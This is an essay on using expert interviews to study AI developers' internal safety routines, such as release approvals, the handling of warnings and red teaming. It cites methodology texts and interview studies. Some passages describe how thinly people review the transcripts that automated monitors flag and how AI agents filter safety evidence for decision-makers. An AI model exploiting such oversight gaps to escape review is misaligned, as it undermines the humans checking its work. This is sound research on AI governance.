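# Expert interviews as a method for studying AI developers' internal safety practices

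## What an expert interview is, and why AI developers' safety practices call for one

An expert interview is a research interview with someone chosen for knowledge that comes with their role or position. Political scientists use such interviews to find out how ministries, parties and lobby groups reach decisions that leave little trace in public records. Researchers who study AI developers, the companies that train AI models, face a similar difficulty because most of the work of testing, monitoring, restricting and releasing AI systems happens out of public view. Interview answers are probably hard to compare across developers, even when researchers ask everyone the same questions in the same order, because informants (the people who speak about their organisation's practice) owe their employer secrecy and have reasons to make it look good.

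### Whose knowledge the interviewer is after

In *Expert interviews*, a handbook chapter for political scientists, Goldberg and Hildebrandt (2018) give the usual reason for choosing the method, which is that the researcher needs information that is barely public or not public at all. They add that the interviewer wants to learn what people know, not their personal views. For example, a safety engineer is worth interviewing about how a model gets released because she sat through the release reviews, but her opinion on whether anyone should build such models belongs in a different study.

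*The problem-centred expert interview*, a methods paper, argues for going beyond explicit knowledge to the individual perspectives that shape what experts do in their field. This argument has some merit for safety work. An engineer's view of which warning signs are worth passing on is personal, but it also determines what reviewers see. An interviewer who asks only about procedure will miss it.

Methodologists have never agreed on who counts as an expert. Von Soest (2023), in *Why Do We Speak to Experts?*, defines experts broadly as people who have specialised information about the process in question or who took part in it. They can be insiders who make decisions or outsiders who analyse them. He distinguishes experts from elites, since a person at the top of an organisation may know little about the event under study. At an AI company, the chief executive may know less about how an incident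 report moves through the company than the engineer who files it. An outside evaluator who has tested models for three companies can describe things that nobody inside any one of them could. Goldberg and Hildebrandt use the term even more broadly, with the example of a German project in which long-term unemployed people served as experts on why the unemployed do not vote, because their own position gave them relevant knowledge.

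Interviews also differ in how tightly the researcher scripts them. In a structured interview, everyone gets the same questions in the same wording and order. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer prepares topics and questions but may skip or rearrange them and ask follow-ups. In an open interview, the interviewer names a theme and lets the conversation develop freely. Von Soest recommends the semi-structured form for most expert interviews because it serves both comparison and context. Goldberg and Hildebrandt claim only that a shared interview guide secures a minimum of comparability, which looks like the safer claim. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) held 22 semi-structured interviews with people who build or reuse datasets for deliberately attacking language models, and they tailored, added or dropped questions for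 each person. Varying the questions this way is sensible when the aim is to understand a practice, but it becomes a problem when the aim is to say that company A does something company B does not. How much script a study needs therefore depends on whether it sets out to explore a field, collect the same facts from several experts or build theory.

Expert interviews are easy to confuse with surveys and journalism. A survey offers many respondents a fixed range of answers and yields counts. It can establish how many employees trust the release review, but it gives the researcher no chance to ask an employee who distrusts it what happened in a particular case. Journalists also look for insiders, but they change their questions from one source to the next as the story develops, and they are not obliged to tell readers how they chose their sources or sorted the answers. Researchers must explain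 both so that others can repeat the study or find its faults.

The third neighbouring method is ethnography, in which the researcher spends weeks or months on site watching people work. Von Soest treats interviews with insiders as a proxy for this kind of observation, which makes them sound second best. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues partly disagree. They argue that observation can reveal habits people do not put into words, but is poor at revealing the reasons and trade-offs behind a choice, which an interviewer can ask about. However, people remember their own work as tidier than it was. To limit this problem, the team read each participant's published papers and datasets beforehand and asked about those. An interviewer studying a confidential release review will seldom have comparable material to ask about.

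### What a published framework leaves open

A safety routine is a repeated internal procedure meant to reduce risk, such as a release review, an incident report or a test before internal use. For example, when a developer has finished training a new model and several hundred of its own engineers want to use it, a routine might specify who can approve that and on what evidence. This decision matters because developers now use their most capable models to write research code and run parts of the research itself, often before anyone outside has access to them.

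AI developers describe some of their safety practices in public safety frameworks, which set out how they will identify, assess and reduce severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that graded these documents, quotes the approval rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards that a deployment requires, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The study gave OpenAI 75% for telling the public how its governance is set up and 10% for sharing information with other companies and with governments.

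Those scores grade a written text, so a company could earn the 75% whether its group argues for a week over each model or approves everything with little scrutiny. The rule doesn't show how long the members have to read the test results, who wrote the summary they receive, or whether the leadership has ever turned down a recommendation.

According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, humans still make the consequential decisions about both internal and external deployment. Those decisions rest with safety committees and senior staff such as chief scientists and chief executives. But much of the material they rely on now passes first through AI agents, which summarise, filter and analyse the results of safety tests. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent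 activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The report is meant to alarm policymakers, and its figures come from what companies chose to disclose, so they are not an independent measurement. They do show how a committee could have the formal power to approve a deployment but judge it on material that it had no part in selecting. Someone who attended the committee's meetings could tell an interviewer whether its members ever ask for the raw transcripts.

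Legal scholars face this gap too. A Verfassungsblog post on method (2025) recommends semi-structured expert interviews to researchers who have read the statute, commentaries and court decisions and still cannot tell whether a rule works as intended.

### Other ways in, and how few researchers take this one

Interviewing would be less attractive if developers published comparable information about their routines. They publish some, but Pistillo and colleagues find that their reporting on the handover of research work to AI agents is voluntary and sporadic, and that each developer uses its own measure. Anthropic says its model "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, while OpenAI says its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Both figures may be right, but one can't be converted into the other.

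A researcher can also send the company a questionnaire. The written answer, given in the company's name, is called a company return. It commits the organisation in a way that no single employee can, and its drafters can consult several departments. But lawyers and press officers may review it first, and a vague sentence stays vague unless the company agrees to answer again. Informants in an interview may be wrong about another team's work, or may describe the routine as they would like it to be, but the interviewer can stop them and ask for an example. An account of any study in this area must therefore state whether it collected company returns or interviews.

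Researchers can rarely go inside a developer to observe its work. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews partly because industrial work of this kind often takes place in proprietary or confidential settings that observers can hardly enter. Some developers have begun to give outside evaluators employee-like access, but the pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes were limited in scope. Interviews can also be hard to get. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 76 people, and three of the 16 who worked in industry agreed to talk, compared with 19 of the other 60.

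AI safety researchers rarely study people by any method. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety from 2020 to 2025, 1.1% (about two dozen) used human studies as a method, compared with 10.5% of the 4,226 papers on AI ethics. Almost 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics.

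The contrast is large enough to hold despite considerable error, but the figure has limitations. A language model sorted the papers using only their titles and abstracts, so it would have missed any interview study that did not mention its interviews in the abstract. Silva also excluded journals, workshops, preprints and industry reports, which are natural places to publish research on how companies govern themselves. And because "human studies" includes every kind of research on people, interviews with developers' own staff can only be a fraction of the 1.1%.

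In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about what keeps them from doing research with human participants. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3), participants (1.8) and collaborators (1.7). One interviewee gave up a planned $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another said a purely computational paper cost less than $1,000. Several junior researchers said their supervisors had steered them away from human subjects. Technical researchers also had a weaker preference for human methods than sociotechnical researchers did, and some found data from people messy. Yet respondents in every discipline the team compared wanted to do more research with human participants than they were doing.

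Bo and colleagues asked about human research in general, much of which tests how AI affects its users. The barriers probably rank differently for interviews with developers' staff. Cost is probably a smaller barrier, since twenty one-hour interviews do not cost 300,000 dollars. Access, which the respondents ranked third, is likely to come first when participants have signed confidentiality agreements and there are only a few companies to recruit from.

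### Comparable accounts

Suppose a researcher gains access to two developers and asks one person at each who approves wide internal use of a new model. The first person names a committee of senior staff, and the second names the head of the research team. The researcher can conclude that the first company has the stricter routine only if the two accounts are comparable, meaning that their differences reflect the routines themselves. Two companies with identical routines could also produce these answers because of how each person understood the question, whom the researcher chose to interview, what each person was permitted to say, or how the researcher coded the answers.

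Two informants' accounts can be comparable without being accurate. If both informants flattered their employers to the same degree, their accounts would still show the difference between the companies, even though both were too favorable. But there is no reason to expect them to flatter their employers equally.

Experts can understand the same question differently. "Wide internal use" may suggest every employee with a laptop to one person and the research staff on a closed system to another. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found this problem with the term "red teaming", which comes from military exercises and in AI means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Twenty of their 22 participants understood it as searching an enormous space of possible prompts for ones that break the model, and judged the work by how many attacks succeeded and how much of the space they covered. The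 other two, who came from language processing, understood it as detecting bad content and judged it against labels fixed beforehand. If both groups are asked in identical words how thorough their red teaming is, they will describe different activities without anyone noticing.

The choice of informant matters because knowledge varies with rank. Goldberg and Hildebrandt point out that managers tend to have the overview and people lower down the detail. Von Soest adds that lower-ranking insiders have less training in giving a polished version of events, and that insiders in general have an interest in looking good. If the first developer put forward its head of policy and the second an evaluation engineer, the answer "a committee" may describe the written rule and "the head of research" the actual practice, and both companies may have that same rule and practice.

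Interviewees also differ in how much they are free to say. Von Soest notes that former members of an organisation are often more willing to provide information than current ones. An employee whose legal department has cleared her to discuss approvals in general terms will give a less detailed account than someone who left a rival company a year ago, but the lack of detail is not evidence about how her employer handles approvals. The worst error here is to record "I can't go into that" as a missing safeguard.

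The last step, and the easiest to overlook, is coding, which means sorting answers into categories so that a researcher can compare or count them. Suppose an informant says that the head of research decides unless the safety team objects. One coder might file this under approval by a single person and another under a veto for the safety team, and both choices would be defensible. Silva's census, which checked its labels against Roytburg and Miller's earlier classification of papers from the same conferences, shows how much such choices can affect results. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety research, only 27.3% were classed as safety in the census. Most of the gap came from definitions, since Roytburg and Miller had counted general work on model reliability as safety and the census had not. If two coders with different definitions of approval each code one developer's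 transcripts, their disagreement will look like a difference between the companies.

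## Explorative, systematising and theory-generating designs

The sociologists Alexander Bogner and Wolfgang Menz sort expert interviews by purpose into explorative, systematising and theory-generating ones, not all of which need comparable accounts. A researcher who does not know how AI developers handle internal warnings needs explorative interviews before she can compare two developers through systematising ones. In theory-generating interviews, a researcher may want to know how safety staff tell a serious warning from a trivial one, and can learn a great deal from answers that are not comparable. The scheme appeared in 2002 in a German volume that Bührmann reviewed in *Rezension* (2004). Stefanie Döringer describes the later English version in *The problem-centred expert interview*.

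### What each design is for

Explorative interviews orient a researcher in a field that outsiders know little about. According to Döringer, they help her structure a complex field and form initial hypotheses. The expert acts as a guide and may work inside the field or know it well from outside, so a lawyer who advises employees on reporting misconduct could be as useful as an engineer. The question guide can be a short list of topics, because the researcher can't yet tell which questions are worth asking. A good answer tells her about something she would not have known to ask about, such as a weekly meeting where staff go through open concerns. She won't compare results across interviews, so they need not be comparable.

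A researcher who uses systematising interviews already knows her topics. She wants the same factual knowledge from every expert, as completely as possible and in comparable form. The experts supply information that she could take from a document if the company published one. She needs a detailed interview guide and has to cover every item in it with every informant. Good answers are specific about who does what, when and on what evidence. An honest "I don't know" is also a good answer because it keeps a guess out of the results.

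In theory-generating interviews, the researcher studies the expert's own judgement. She tries to reconstruct the assumptions and rules of thumb on which experts act, and builds theory from them. Döringer reports that Bogner and Menz prescribe no technique for this, though they suggest an open interview guide organised by theme. The best answers show how the expert reasons, often through a story about a particular case or a remark so obvious to the expert that she nearly leaves it out. The researcher compares answers to find a pattern that explains them, so she does not need everyone to have answered the same question.

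Franz and Kopp (2004), in *Betriebliche Experteninterviews*, describe expert interviews in firms that range from completely unguided to largely standardised, depending on the aim, the setting and the person. Adjusting the format to the aim makes sense in any study, but researchers conducting systematising interviews should not adjust it to the person.

### Technical, process and interpretive knowledge

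Bogner and Menz also distinguish three forms of expert knowledge. Technical knowledge is specialised information about a field, such as data and how its tools work. For example, a safety engineer may know how many attack prompts a model must refuse to pass a test. Process knowledge comes from taking part in something, and covers routines, interactions between people and how an institution really operates. The same engineer may know that the release committee gets her summary the night before it meets. Interpretive knowledge consists of the mostly unstated viewpoints and rules of thumb that guide an expert's decisions. The engineer may treat a failure she has seen once as noise and one she has seen three times as a problem, without ever having told anyone.

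According to Döringer, researchers use explorative and systematising interviews to gather technical and process knowledge, and theory-generating interviews to gather interpretive knowledge. Most questions about safety routines call for process knowledge, which is harder to compare across interviewees than technical knowledge because it depends on each person's role. Two people who know the pass mark for a test should give the same number, but someone who presents results at a release review may describe the review very differently from someone who approves them.

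The three forms of knowledge are harder to separate in a transcript than in theory. Döringer interviewed people involved in the economic development of two small Austrian cities, and one mayor told her that he worked in a network of three with an entrepreneur and a regional chairman. They had never divided up responsibilities, but they met regularly, sometimes over coffee, to settle the next steps. She classified this as interpretive knowledge because it indicated how much the mayor relied on trust and on a small, closed circle, but notes that a researcher with another interest could have classified the same words as process knowledge because they describe how the three reached decisions. Following Bogner and Menz, she concludes that the form of knowledge is a result of the analysis, not a property of what the expert said.

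The distinction between systematising and theory-generating designs matters when a study uses one set of transcripts for both. If a safety lead says that her team "only escalates real blockers", one researcher can record an escalation route and another can ask what the team counts as a real blocker. Both readings are legitimate, but a researcher who switches between them from one company to the next will end up comparing one company's procedure with another's outlook.

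### The quarrel over what experts are for

The typology grew out of a disagreement about why researchers should interview experts. Meuser et al. (1989) found that methods textbooks barely mentioned the expert interview. They located only one monograph on its peculiarities, Dexter's *Elite and Specialized Interviewing* (1970), which stressed how much such interviews differ from a standardised survey. Michael Meuser and Ulrike Nagel then supplied their own definition. According to Bührmann's summary of their 1991 essay, the researcher studies the expert as the holder of a function and leaves aside the rest of the person's life. Meuser and Nagel counted people as experts if they were responsible for developing, carrying out or controlling a solution, or had privileged access to people or decisions. They were interested in the knowledge of practice that people in such positions share.

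Looking for knowledge that experts share suits a study of release managers as a profession better than it suits a comparison of companies. Suppose the release manager at one developer reads every raw test result, while her counterparts at three others read summaries. A researcher looking for shared knowledge will tend to set her habit aside as an individual case, although it may be the most important difference between the four companies.

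Jochen Gläser and Grit Laudel, who wrote a widely used German textbook on the method, define an expert more simply, as anyone with special knowledge of the social facts under study. In their approach, the researcher treats that person as a source. Goldberg and Hildebrandt base their advice for political scientists on the same approach. The approach suits systematising interviews, since a fact such as the date of a safety test should be the same whoever reports it.

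Bogner et al. (2014), in *Wer ist ein Experte?*, reject this definition as too broad, because everybody has special knowledge of something and every qualitative interview would therefore count as an expert interview. They also object that it ignores real inequalities, such as hierarchies that persist inside companies. In their view, researchers interview experts because an expert's knowledge and judgement shape the conditions under which other people act. A head of safety who can decide what counts as a serious warning would clearly qualify on this basis, while the long-term unemployed in the German project on non-voting probably would not.

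If experts have that kind of influence, it is a mistake to treat them as neutral sources. A head of safety who explains what makes a warning serious is describing a standard she applies, so her opinion is part of the routine. Bogner and Menz also doubt that an interviewer can draw information out of an expert without affecting it. Bührmann reports that Bogner and Menz want researchers to treat the effects of the conversation as productive, not merely as interference. For example, what experts say may depend on whether they take the interviewer for a knowledgeable colleague, a layperson or a critic. Döringer notes that an interviewer taken for a layperson tends to get long explanations, including some of things she already knows, while a suspected critic may get very little.

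A researcher building a theory can learn from a guarded answer, because it shows what the informant thinks needs defending. But guarded answers are a problem when comparing two developers. If one informant took the interviewer for a colleague and the other took them for a critic, the second informant's company will look as if it had less to report.

Some methodologists doubt that expert interviews are a separate method. Karsten Kassner and Petra Wassermann pointed out that nobody speaks of a "civil servant interview" or a "housewife interview", so it is odd to define a method by the people it is used on. Bogner et al. reply that the influence of expert knowledge gives researchers a distinct reason to interview experts. This justifies theory-generating interviews better than explorative or systematising ones, because a researcher who only wants to know whether a developer tests its models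 before internal use has no special need for a theory of expert power.

Gläser and Laudel's view holds up well for factual questions. For example, whether a company requires a signature before its own engineers may use a new model does not depend on anyone's outlook. The view is weaker when a question contains a word of judgement, such as "serious", "adequate" or "independent", because the answer includes the informant's own standard. A researcher can partly avoid this problem by asking about signatures, dates and named roles.

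### Döringer's combination

Döringer found the theory-generating interview appealing but felt it came with too few instructions. She therefore combined it with the psychologist Andreas Witzel's problem-centred interview, in which the interviewer starts by listening and gradually intervenes more. She wanted to find out how a few influential people had changed the economy of their region, sometimes without holding any official position.

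She began each interview with the expert's background and tasks. Then she asked for the whole story of the regional change, from the first idea to the present day, including who had taken part, and listened without interrupting. Afterwards she returned to episodes in the story, asking for instance how an informant had dealt with entrepreneurs who were sceptical of the plan. She also used mirroring, which means putting her own interpretation of events to the informant. When she suggested to one entrepreneur that politicians and business worked by common agreement, the entrepreneur confirmed that coordination went well but added that entrepreneurs did not want politicians to manipulate them. The entrepreneur might not have mentioned manipulation if she had only asked how well coordination worked.

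Witzel's format also allows for confrontation, in which the interviewer points out a contradiction. Döringer left this out because she feared that experts would become defensive. Some experts talked at length during the opening story and then had less time than they had promised, so she had to choose between the story and her remaining questions. But her follow-up questions helped with experts who were used to being interviewed and fell back on what she calls "standard stories". Spokespeople and senior staff at AI developers presumably also have standard stories that they have told many times.

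Döringer says that the problem-centred format makes interviews easier to compare. It did in her study because her informants were talking about the same local events, so she could check whether two people described their relationship in the same way. Informants at rival AI developers will rarely have experienced the same event. Their stories may both be about warnings but differ in so many other ways that the researcher cannot tell which differences are due to the company.

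### One warning, three sets of questions

Suppose an engineer is testing a new model nine days before its planned release. She finds that it will help a user break into a computer network if the user splits the request into harmless-looking steps, and she writes this up. A researcher wants to know whether and how a warning like hers reaches the person at the company who decides if the release goes ahead.

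With an explorative design, the researcher might ask a former employee, "When someone on a technical team thinks that a model isn't ready, what can happen to that concern?" and then, "Which people, meetings or documents should I know about to understand this?" The answers could reveal routes she had not imagined, such as a chat channel where engineers post concerns, or an AI system that sorts reports before any person reads them. She would also learn the company's vocabulary and could form a hypothesis, for example that people pass on concerns about delays faster than concerns about misuse.

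The researcher cannot conclude that a route does not exist just because the informant did not mention it, or say how often anyone uses the chat channel. If a second informant, at another developer, talks only about a formal review, she has two topics to raise in later interviews but no finding yet about either company.

For a systematising study, a researcher would need narrower questions. She could ask every informant, "On the day your company released its most recent model, who had to receive an employee's written safety concern before the release could go ahead?" and then, "Could any of those people have stopped the release without someone else's agreement, and if so, what was their role?" She would need to define "written safety concern" before asking and use the same definition in every interview.

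She could use these answers to list, for each company, the roles that informants name and the powers they attribute to them. If one informant says the head of security can stop a release alone and another says only the chief executive can, she has found a difference in the reported rule. The answers would not show whether anybody has used the power, or whether the head of security would dare to. They could also mislead her about a company where engineers raise concerns aloud at a daily meeting. Its informant would truthfully answer "nobody", because nobody has to receive anything in writing, even though warnings may get through faster there than anywhere else.

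A theory-generating interview would start from a case, with a prompt such as "Tell me about a warning you helped deal with, from when you first heard of it until it was settled." The follow-up questions depend on the story. If the informant says in passing that the problem was "not a blocker", the interviewer can ask, "How could you tell?" The informant might reply that a blocker is something an outside researcher would find within a week of release, or that a certain team worries about everything, so its reports count for less.

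Such replies could support a theory of how organisations filter warnings. In the first case, the company judges the engineer's finding by how likely it is to cause public embarrassment, and in the second by who reported it. A careful engineer's warning would then be disregarded if it came from a team with little standing, even though every formal step worked. But two stories don't establish that the companies filter warnings differently, because the informants chose which stories to tell and a colleague might have chosen another.

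### Red teamers in China

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) examines how organisations in China practise red teaming on generative AI. The researchers interviewed 17 individuals and did not collect written answers from companies. They found their first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and asked them to recruit others. After two pilot interviews, they revised the questions and their order. The other 15 interviews lasted between 26 and 102 minutes, with an average of 46.

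Six of those 15 people worked on AI risks inside technology companies, two at outside red-teaming firms, two on government projects and five as university researchers. More than half had been doing red teaming for less than a year. The interviewers asked them about their typical day, attack methods, automated tools, cooperation with other departments and the strain of looking at harmful material.

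Ren and colleagues found that red teaming tends to come late. Eleven informants said it happened after the software had been built, and four said it happened just before public release. By then a serious finding means expensive changes, and the organisation may resist it. One informant from an outside firm recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another said his team broke far enough into a weather-forecasting system to pause its sensors. Managers eventually ordered the attacks to stop, and the defenders had no way to repair the weakness.

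Besides resistance, the study identifies two other obstacles. One is inertia, where red teamers find little because they know the defence too well or because a manager has told them to avoid attacks that others have already published. The other is what Ren and colleagues call mediocracy, or doing just enough to stay out of trouble with regulators. For example, one outside expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at an e-commerce platform said her company was content to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would look at the worst offender.

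The informants also described red teaming as low-status work. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. At one company, according to a woman who worked there, managers gradually moved women onto reviewing AI-generated pornography after men complained about it or left.

The study by Ren and colleagues comes closest to the theory-generating design in its purpose and analysis. The team coded the transcripts without fixed categories and arrived at concepts that explain why a company can employ red teamers and still not act on what they find. They did not aim to tabulate the procedures of named companies. The study is also partly explorative, because hardly anyone had described this work before. It borrows from the systematising design by using the same protocol for industry and academic informants to make their answers comparable.

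The weakest part is the comparison in which Ren and colleagues describe academic red teaming as more systematic and more ethically motivated than industrial red teaming. University researchers talking about their own projects have chosen the aims, which is mostly not true of company employees talking about their jobs. Asking both groups the same questions doesn't remove that difference. The sample also had five academics, so a couple of unusually idealistic ones could have produced much of the contrast.

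The sample is also a problem if experts are, as Bogner and his co-authors define them, people whose judgement shapes what others can do. According to the study, many of these red teamers had very little influence. Managers decided what became of their findings, but the sample includes only one product manager. The study therefore reconstructs much of the managers' reasoning from what their subordinates said about it. An interviewer would have to ask the boss who wanted the defenders to win, for example, whether he was protecting a launch date or thought the test had gone beyond what the client ordered.

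The red teamers' accounts are still just as valuable as evidence of what happened to them. They can report that they received an order and that the attacks stopped, and companies are unlikely to publish this kind of process knowledge.

### Where a fixed question sequence belongs

A fixed question sequence, as in a structured interview, suits the systematising design because the researcher has decided beforehand what she wants to compare. If she asks every informant the same question about who can stop a release, she can rule out her own rephrasing as the reason their answers differ. Informants may still understand the question differently, which is why survey researchers run experiments on standardised wording. The fixed sequence also keeps her from forgetting a question, so a gap in the results means that an informant did not answer.

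Fixing the questions in the same way would spoil explorative interviews, because the researcher would be held to questions she wrote when she knew least about the topic. In the example of the engineer's warning, she would have asked four developers about written concerns before anyone could tell her about the chat channel. Ren and colleagues changed the wording and order of their questions after only two interviews, both with people who already worked in the field.

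With a fixed guide, theory-generating interviews would lose the follow-up that matters most. The researcher cannot plan to ask "How could you tell?" before she knows that the informant will call something "not a blocker". She could prepare a general prompt, such as a request to explain any judgement about how serious a problem was, but she would still have to recognise the judgement during the interview. A fixed order would also break up the informant's story. What informants mention first, and what they leave until someone asks, can show what they consider important, but the researcher cannot see this if they have to follow the order of the guide.

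A researcher can combine the designs by using them at different stages. She can start with explorative interviews with former employees and outside evaluators, then use their terms to write a fixed set of questions. Mixing fixed and open questions in one interview is harder. Döringer reports that Witzel and Herwig Reiter recommend leaving the questions needed to compare interviews until the end, because they disrupt the conversation. But by then one informant may have spent forty minutes describing a warning that management ignored, and another describing one that stopped a release. When asked who can stop a release, each may answer with that case in mind. When comparing developers, it is therefore safer to ask the fixed questions first, even though the stories told afterwards will be less spontaneous.

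## Choosing informants and getting access to them

Suppose a developer tests every new model's hacking ability before its own engineers may use the model. At least four people could describe this routine to a researcher: the person who wrote the policy, the engineer who runs the test, the manager who approves the release, and someone who has left the company. They know different things, and each has something different to gain by describing it.

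### Who counts as an expert

In *Interviews mit Eliten* (2008), Littig treats expert status as something the researcher confers for a particular question. In a study of hiring and dismissal, for example, the experts are personnel managers and executives, and perhaps also someone who represents disabled employees. Bogner et al. add that researchers also tend by convention to approach people who already hold a title or sit on a committee, and they warn against relying on that uncritically. At an AI developer, researchers who followed this convention would approach the staff who speak about safety at conferences, and could easily miss an engineer who noticed that nobody repeated the hacking test after the last round of training.

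Littig, like Bogner et al., defines experts as having some power, and she distinguishes two kinds. People with shaping power can set binding definitions of a problem and binding solutions. People with interpretive power supply the concepts that others use to understand a problem and justify decisions. Elites have more shaping power because they hold the top decision-making positions, but they don't necessarily have much interpretive power. She calls someone with specialised knowledge but no power a specialist.

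Under this scheme, a chief executive who can overrule the safety team belongs to the elite. A policy author who decided what "severe" means is an expert, even if she approves nothing. The engineer may be only a specialist if she runs the test exactly as instructed. A strict reading would exclude her, although she knows whether the test took place. Littig doubts that reaching the top is always worth the effort, and suggests that interviewing people lower down may be more productive. She cites a study of international companies in which researchers interviewed 90 people, mainly middle managers, whom they expected to know more about daily operations than their superiors did.

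If the aim is to compare routines, it makes sense to choose informants by what they know. Their power is still worth recording because it helps predict what they will want to defend.

### What each informant sees, misses and stands to gain

The person who wrote a safety policy knows what it was for, which alternatives the company rejected and perhaps which words the lawyers changed. But she may never have watched anyone apply it. If practice now differs from the text, she might not know, and she has little reason to check, since her professional reputation is tied to the policy.

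An engineer who tested a model can say which version she tested, how many days she had and whether someone cut the test short when the schedule slipped. Von Soest quotes the political scientists George and Bennett, who observed that officials who worked on an issue every day often remember how a decision came about better than the superiors who made it. But the engineer may not attend the meeting where her results are discussed, so she may have to guess why the company released the model anyway. She would like her test to look rigorous, and she may also want the managers to look careless, especially if she has been asking for more staff.

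Only the manager who approves a model sees the test results alongside the launch date, the legal advice and the security team's objections, and can explain why she accepted a risk. However, she probably sees a summary of the results and gives the matter an hour between other decisions. She also has the most to lose from a frank answer, because saying that the company approved a model too quickly would mean criticizing her own decision.

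Former employees no longer have a boss to please, but a non-disclosure agreement may still bind them, and they may still own shares. They could also hold a grudge against the company. Von Soest warns that former insiders become less like insiders the longer they have been away. This matters a great deal at companies that often rewrite their procedures. Someone who left eighteen months ago may accurately describe a routine that no longer exists, and a researcher who compares her account with that of a current employee at another developer could mistake a change over time for a difference between companies.

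Interviewers like informants who understand their questions and answer at length. Policy staff tend to do this well because explaining the company to outsiders is part of their job. A test engineer may answer in three words, and the interviewer may be at fault. Laudel and Gläser (2007), in *Interviewing Scientists*, ask how well a sociologist has to understand scientists' work in order to explain their behaviour, and complain that methodologists have neglected the problem. An interviewer who cannot tell a test of a finished model from a test of an earlier version will not notice when the engineer's short answer contradicts what the policy staff said.

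### One voice per company

A researcher who interviews one informant per developer cannot tell differences between the companies from differences between the informants. If four informants at four developers give four different accounts, she cannot tell how much of the variation comes from their rank, memory, loyalty or mood. Asking them all the same questions in the same order does not solve this, because the informants still differ. According to von Soest, a single expert interview has almost no value as evidence unless the researcher can check it against other interviews or data.

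Von Soest's own research on political interference in the tax administrations of two African countries shows how much an informant's position can affect their account. The leaders of the tax agencies generally described the situation favourably, but tax officers in one country described how politicians interfered in their daily work. Interviewees said that some companies owned by government politicians had never been audited, and that managers would tell staff to stay away from a certain man because he was "difficult". Had von Soest spoken only to an agency head in one country and a tax officer in the other, he could have mistaken a difference between ranks for a difference between countries. He avoided this by interviewing both leaders and operational staff, as well as outsiders such as tax advisers and businesspeople.

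A researcher comparing AI developers should interview people in the same roles at each one. She needs to define the roles by what people do, because job titles vary. For example, she can ask for "the person who ran the last hacking test before your most recent release", whether the company has a large evaluation department or gives the job to a security engineer. If nobody ran one, that is a finding about the company's testing routine. If one person both ran the test and approved the release, she has learned something about the company's checks, but she has only one informant instead of the two she needed.

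A researcher who can interview people in a given role at only some developers should leave that role out when she compares developers. If she interviews a manager at only one company, for example, the manager's account can still go into the description of that company, but it shouldn't count towards a claim that the company is stricter or laxer than its rivals.

Matching informants by role also leaves differences between individuals. If one manager reports more problems than her counterpart at another company, she may be franker or her company's safety practices may be worse, and a researcher who interviews only one manager per company can't tell which. Interviewing two people in the same role at the same company at least shows how much colleagues' accounts differ.

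### How many interviews are enough

Some methodologists recommend a number of interviews, some give a rule for when to stop, and others decline to do either. The best-known number is twelve, from *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* by Guest, Bunce and Johnson. They analysed sixty interviews with women in two West African countries and noted when each theme first appeared. Of the 36 themes that were frequent in the full set, 34 had appeared within the first six interviews and 35 within the first twelve. They concluded that twelve should be enough to understand the common perceptions of a fairly homogeneous group, but cautioned that this does not apply to unstructured, exploratory interviews.

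Many researchers set no number of interviews beforehand and stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews bring no new information or themes. Others reject any general answer to how many interviews are enough. *How many qualitative interviews is enough?*, a collection of views from experienced researchers edited by Baker and Edwards, has become a standard reference for the reply "it depends". Von Soest recommends as many interviews as possible, while allowing for populations that are hard to reach.

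Published studies do not settle how many interviews are enough. *How many interviews do I need?* (Elmholdt et al., 2026) examined 562 interview studies published in six leading management journals between 2010 and 2019. The number of interviews ranged from 2 to 682, with a median of 46 and a mean of 60, and 84% of the articles gave no explicit justification for their number. Methods texts often advise more interviews for studies that compare groups or levels of an organisation. But studies of several levels averaged 64 interviews and studies of a single level 54, a small difference given how widely the numbers varied. Studies of several sites had somewhat more interviews than studies of one, but this also explained little of the variation. Because these figures only describe what leading journals published, the median of 46 is not evidence that 46 interviews are enough.

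When a study compares developers, the number of interviews at each company matters more than the total. Twelve interviews across six companies might well reach saturation overall, meaning that the last informant mentions no new kind of release review. But the researcher would still have only two people to tell her which kind each company uses. Because the informants work under different safety practices, which are what she is studying, she also has to judge saturation separately for each company.

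The number of informants needed also depends on the question. Two well-placed informants who agree, and who have not consulted each other, may be enough to establish that a company has a release committee. A researcher would need many more to find out whether employees feel free to bring that committee bad news, and the number needed for a reliable company score is a statistical question. A modest design, with two people in each of four roles at five developers, would require forty interviews.

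### What 182 invitations produced

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) offers some evidence of how hard it would be to recruit forty informants. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, or about one in seven. They studied views on whether AI systems will come to do AI research themselves and what risks would follow, rather than safety routines. The study is still a useful measure of access because the team wanted people from the same few companies.

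At the time, seven of the 25 participants worked at frontier developers, which the team defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Another four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three came from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. Two earlier interview studies on the automation of AI research were smaller, with eight and five participants.

Field and colleagues recruited 25 participants in three ways. They found seven by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and writing to authors who had built relevant tools or argued for or against an intelligence explosion (runaway progress as AI systems design better AI systems). Eight came from workshops at two machine learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts made in MATS, a research training programme in AI alignment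 that also funded the study.

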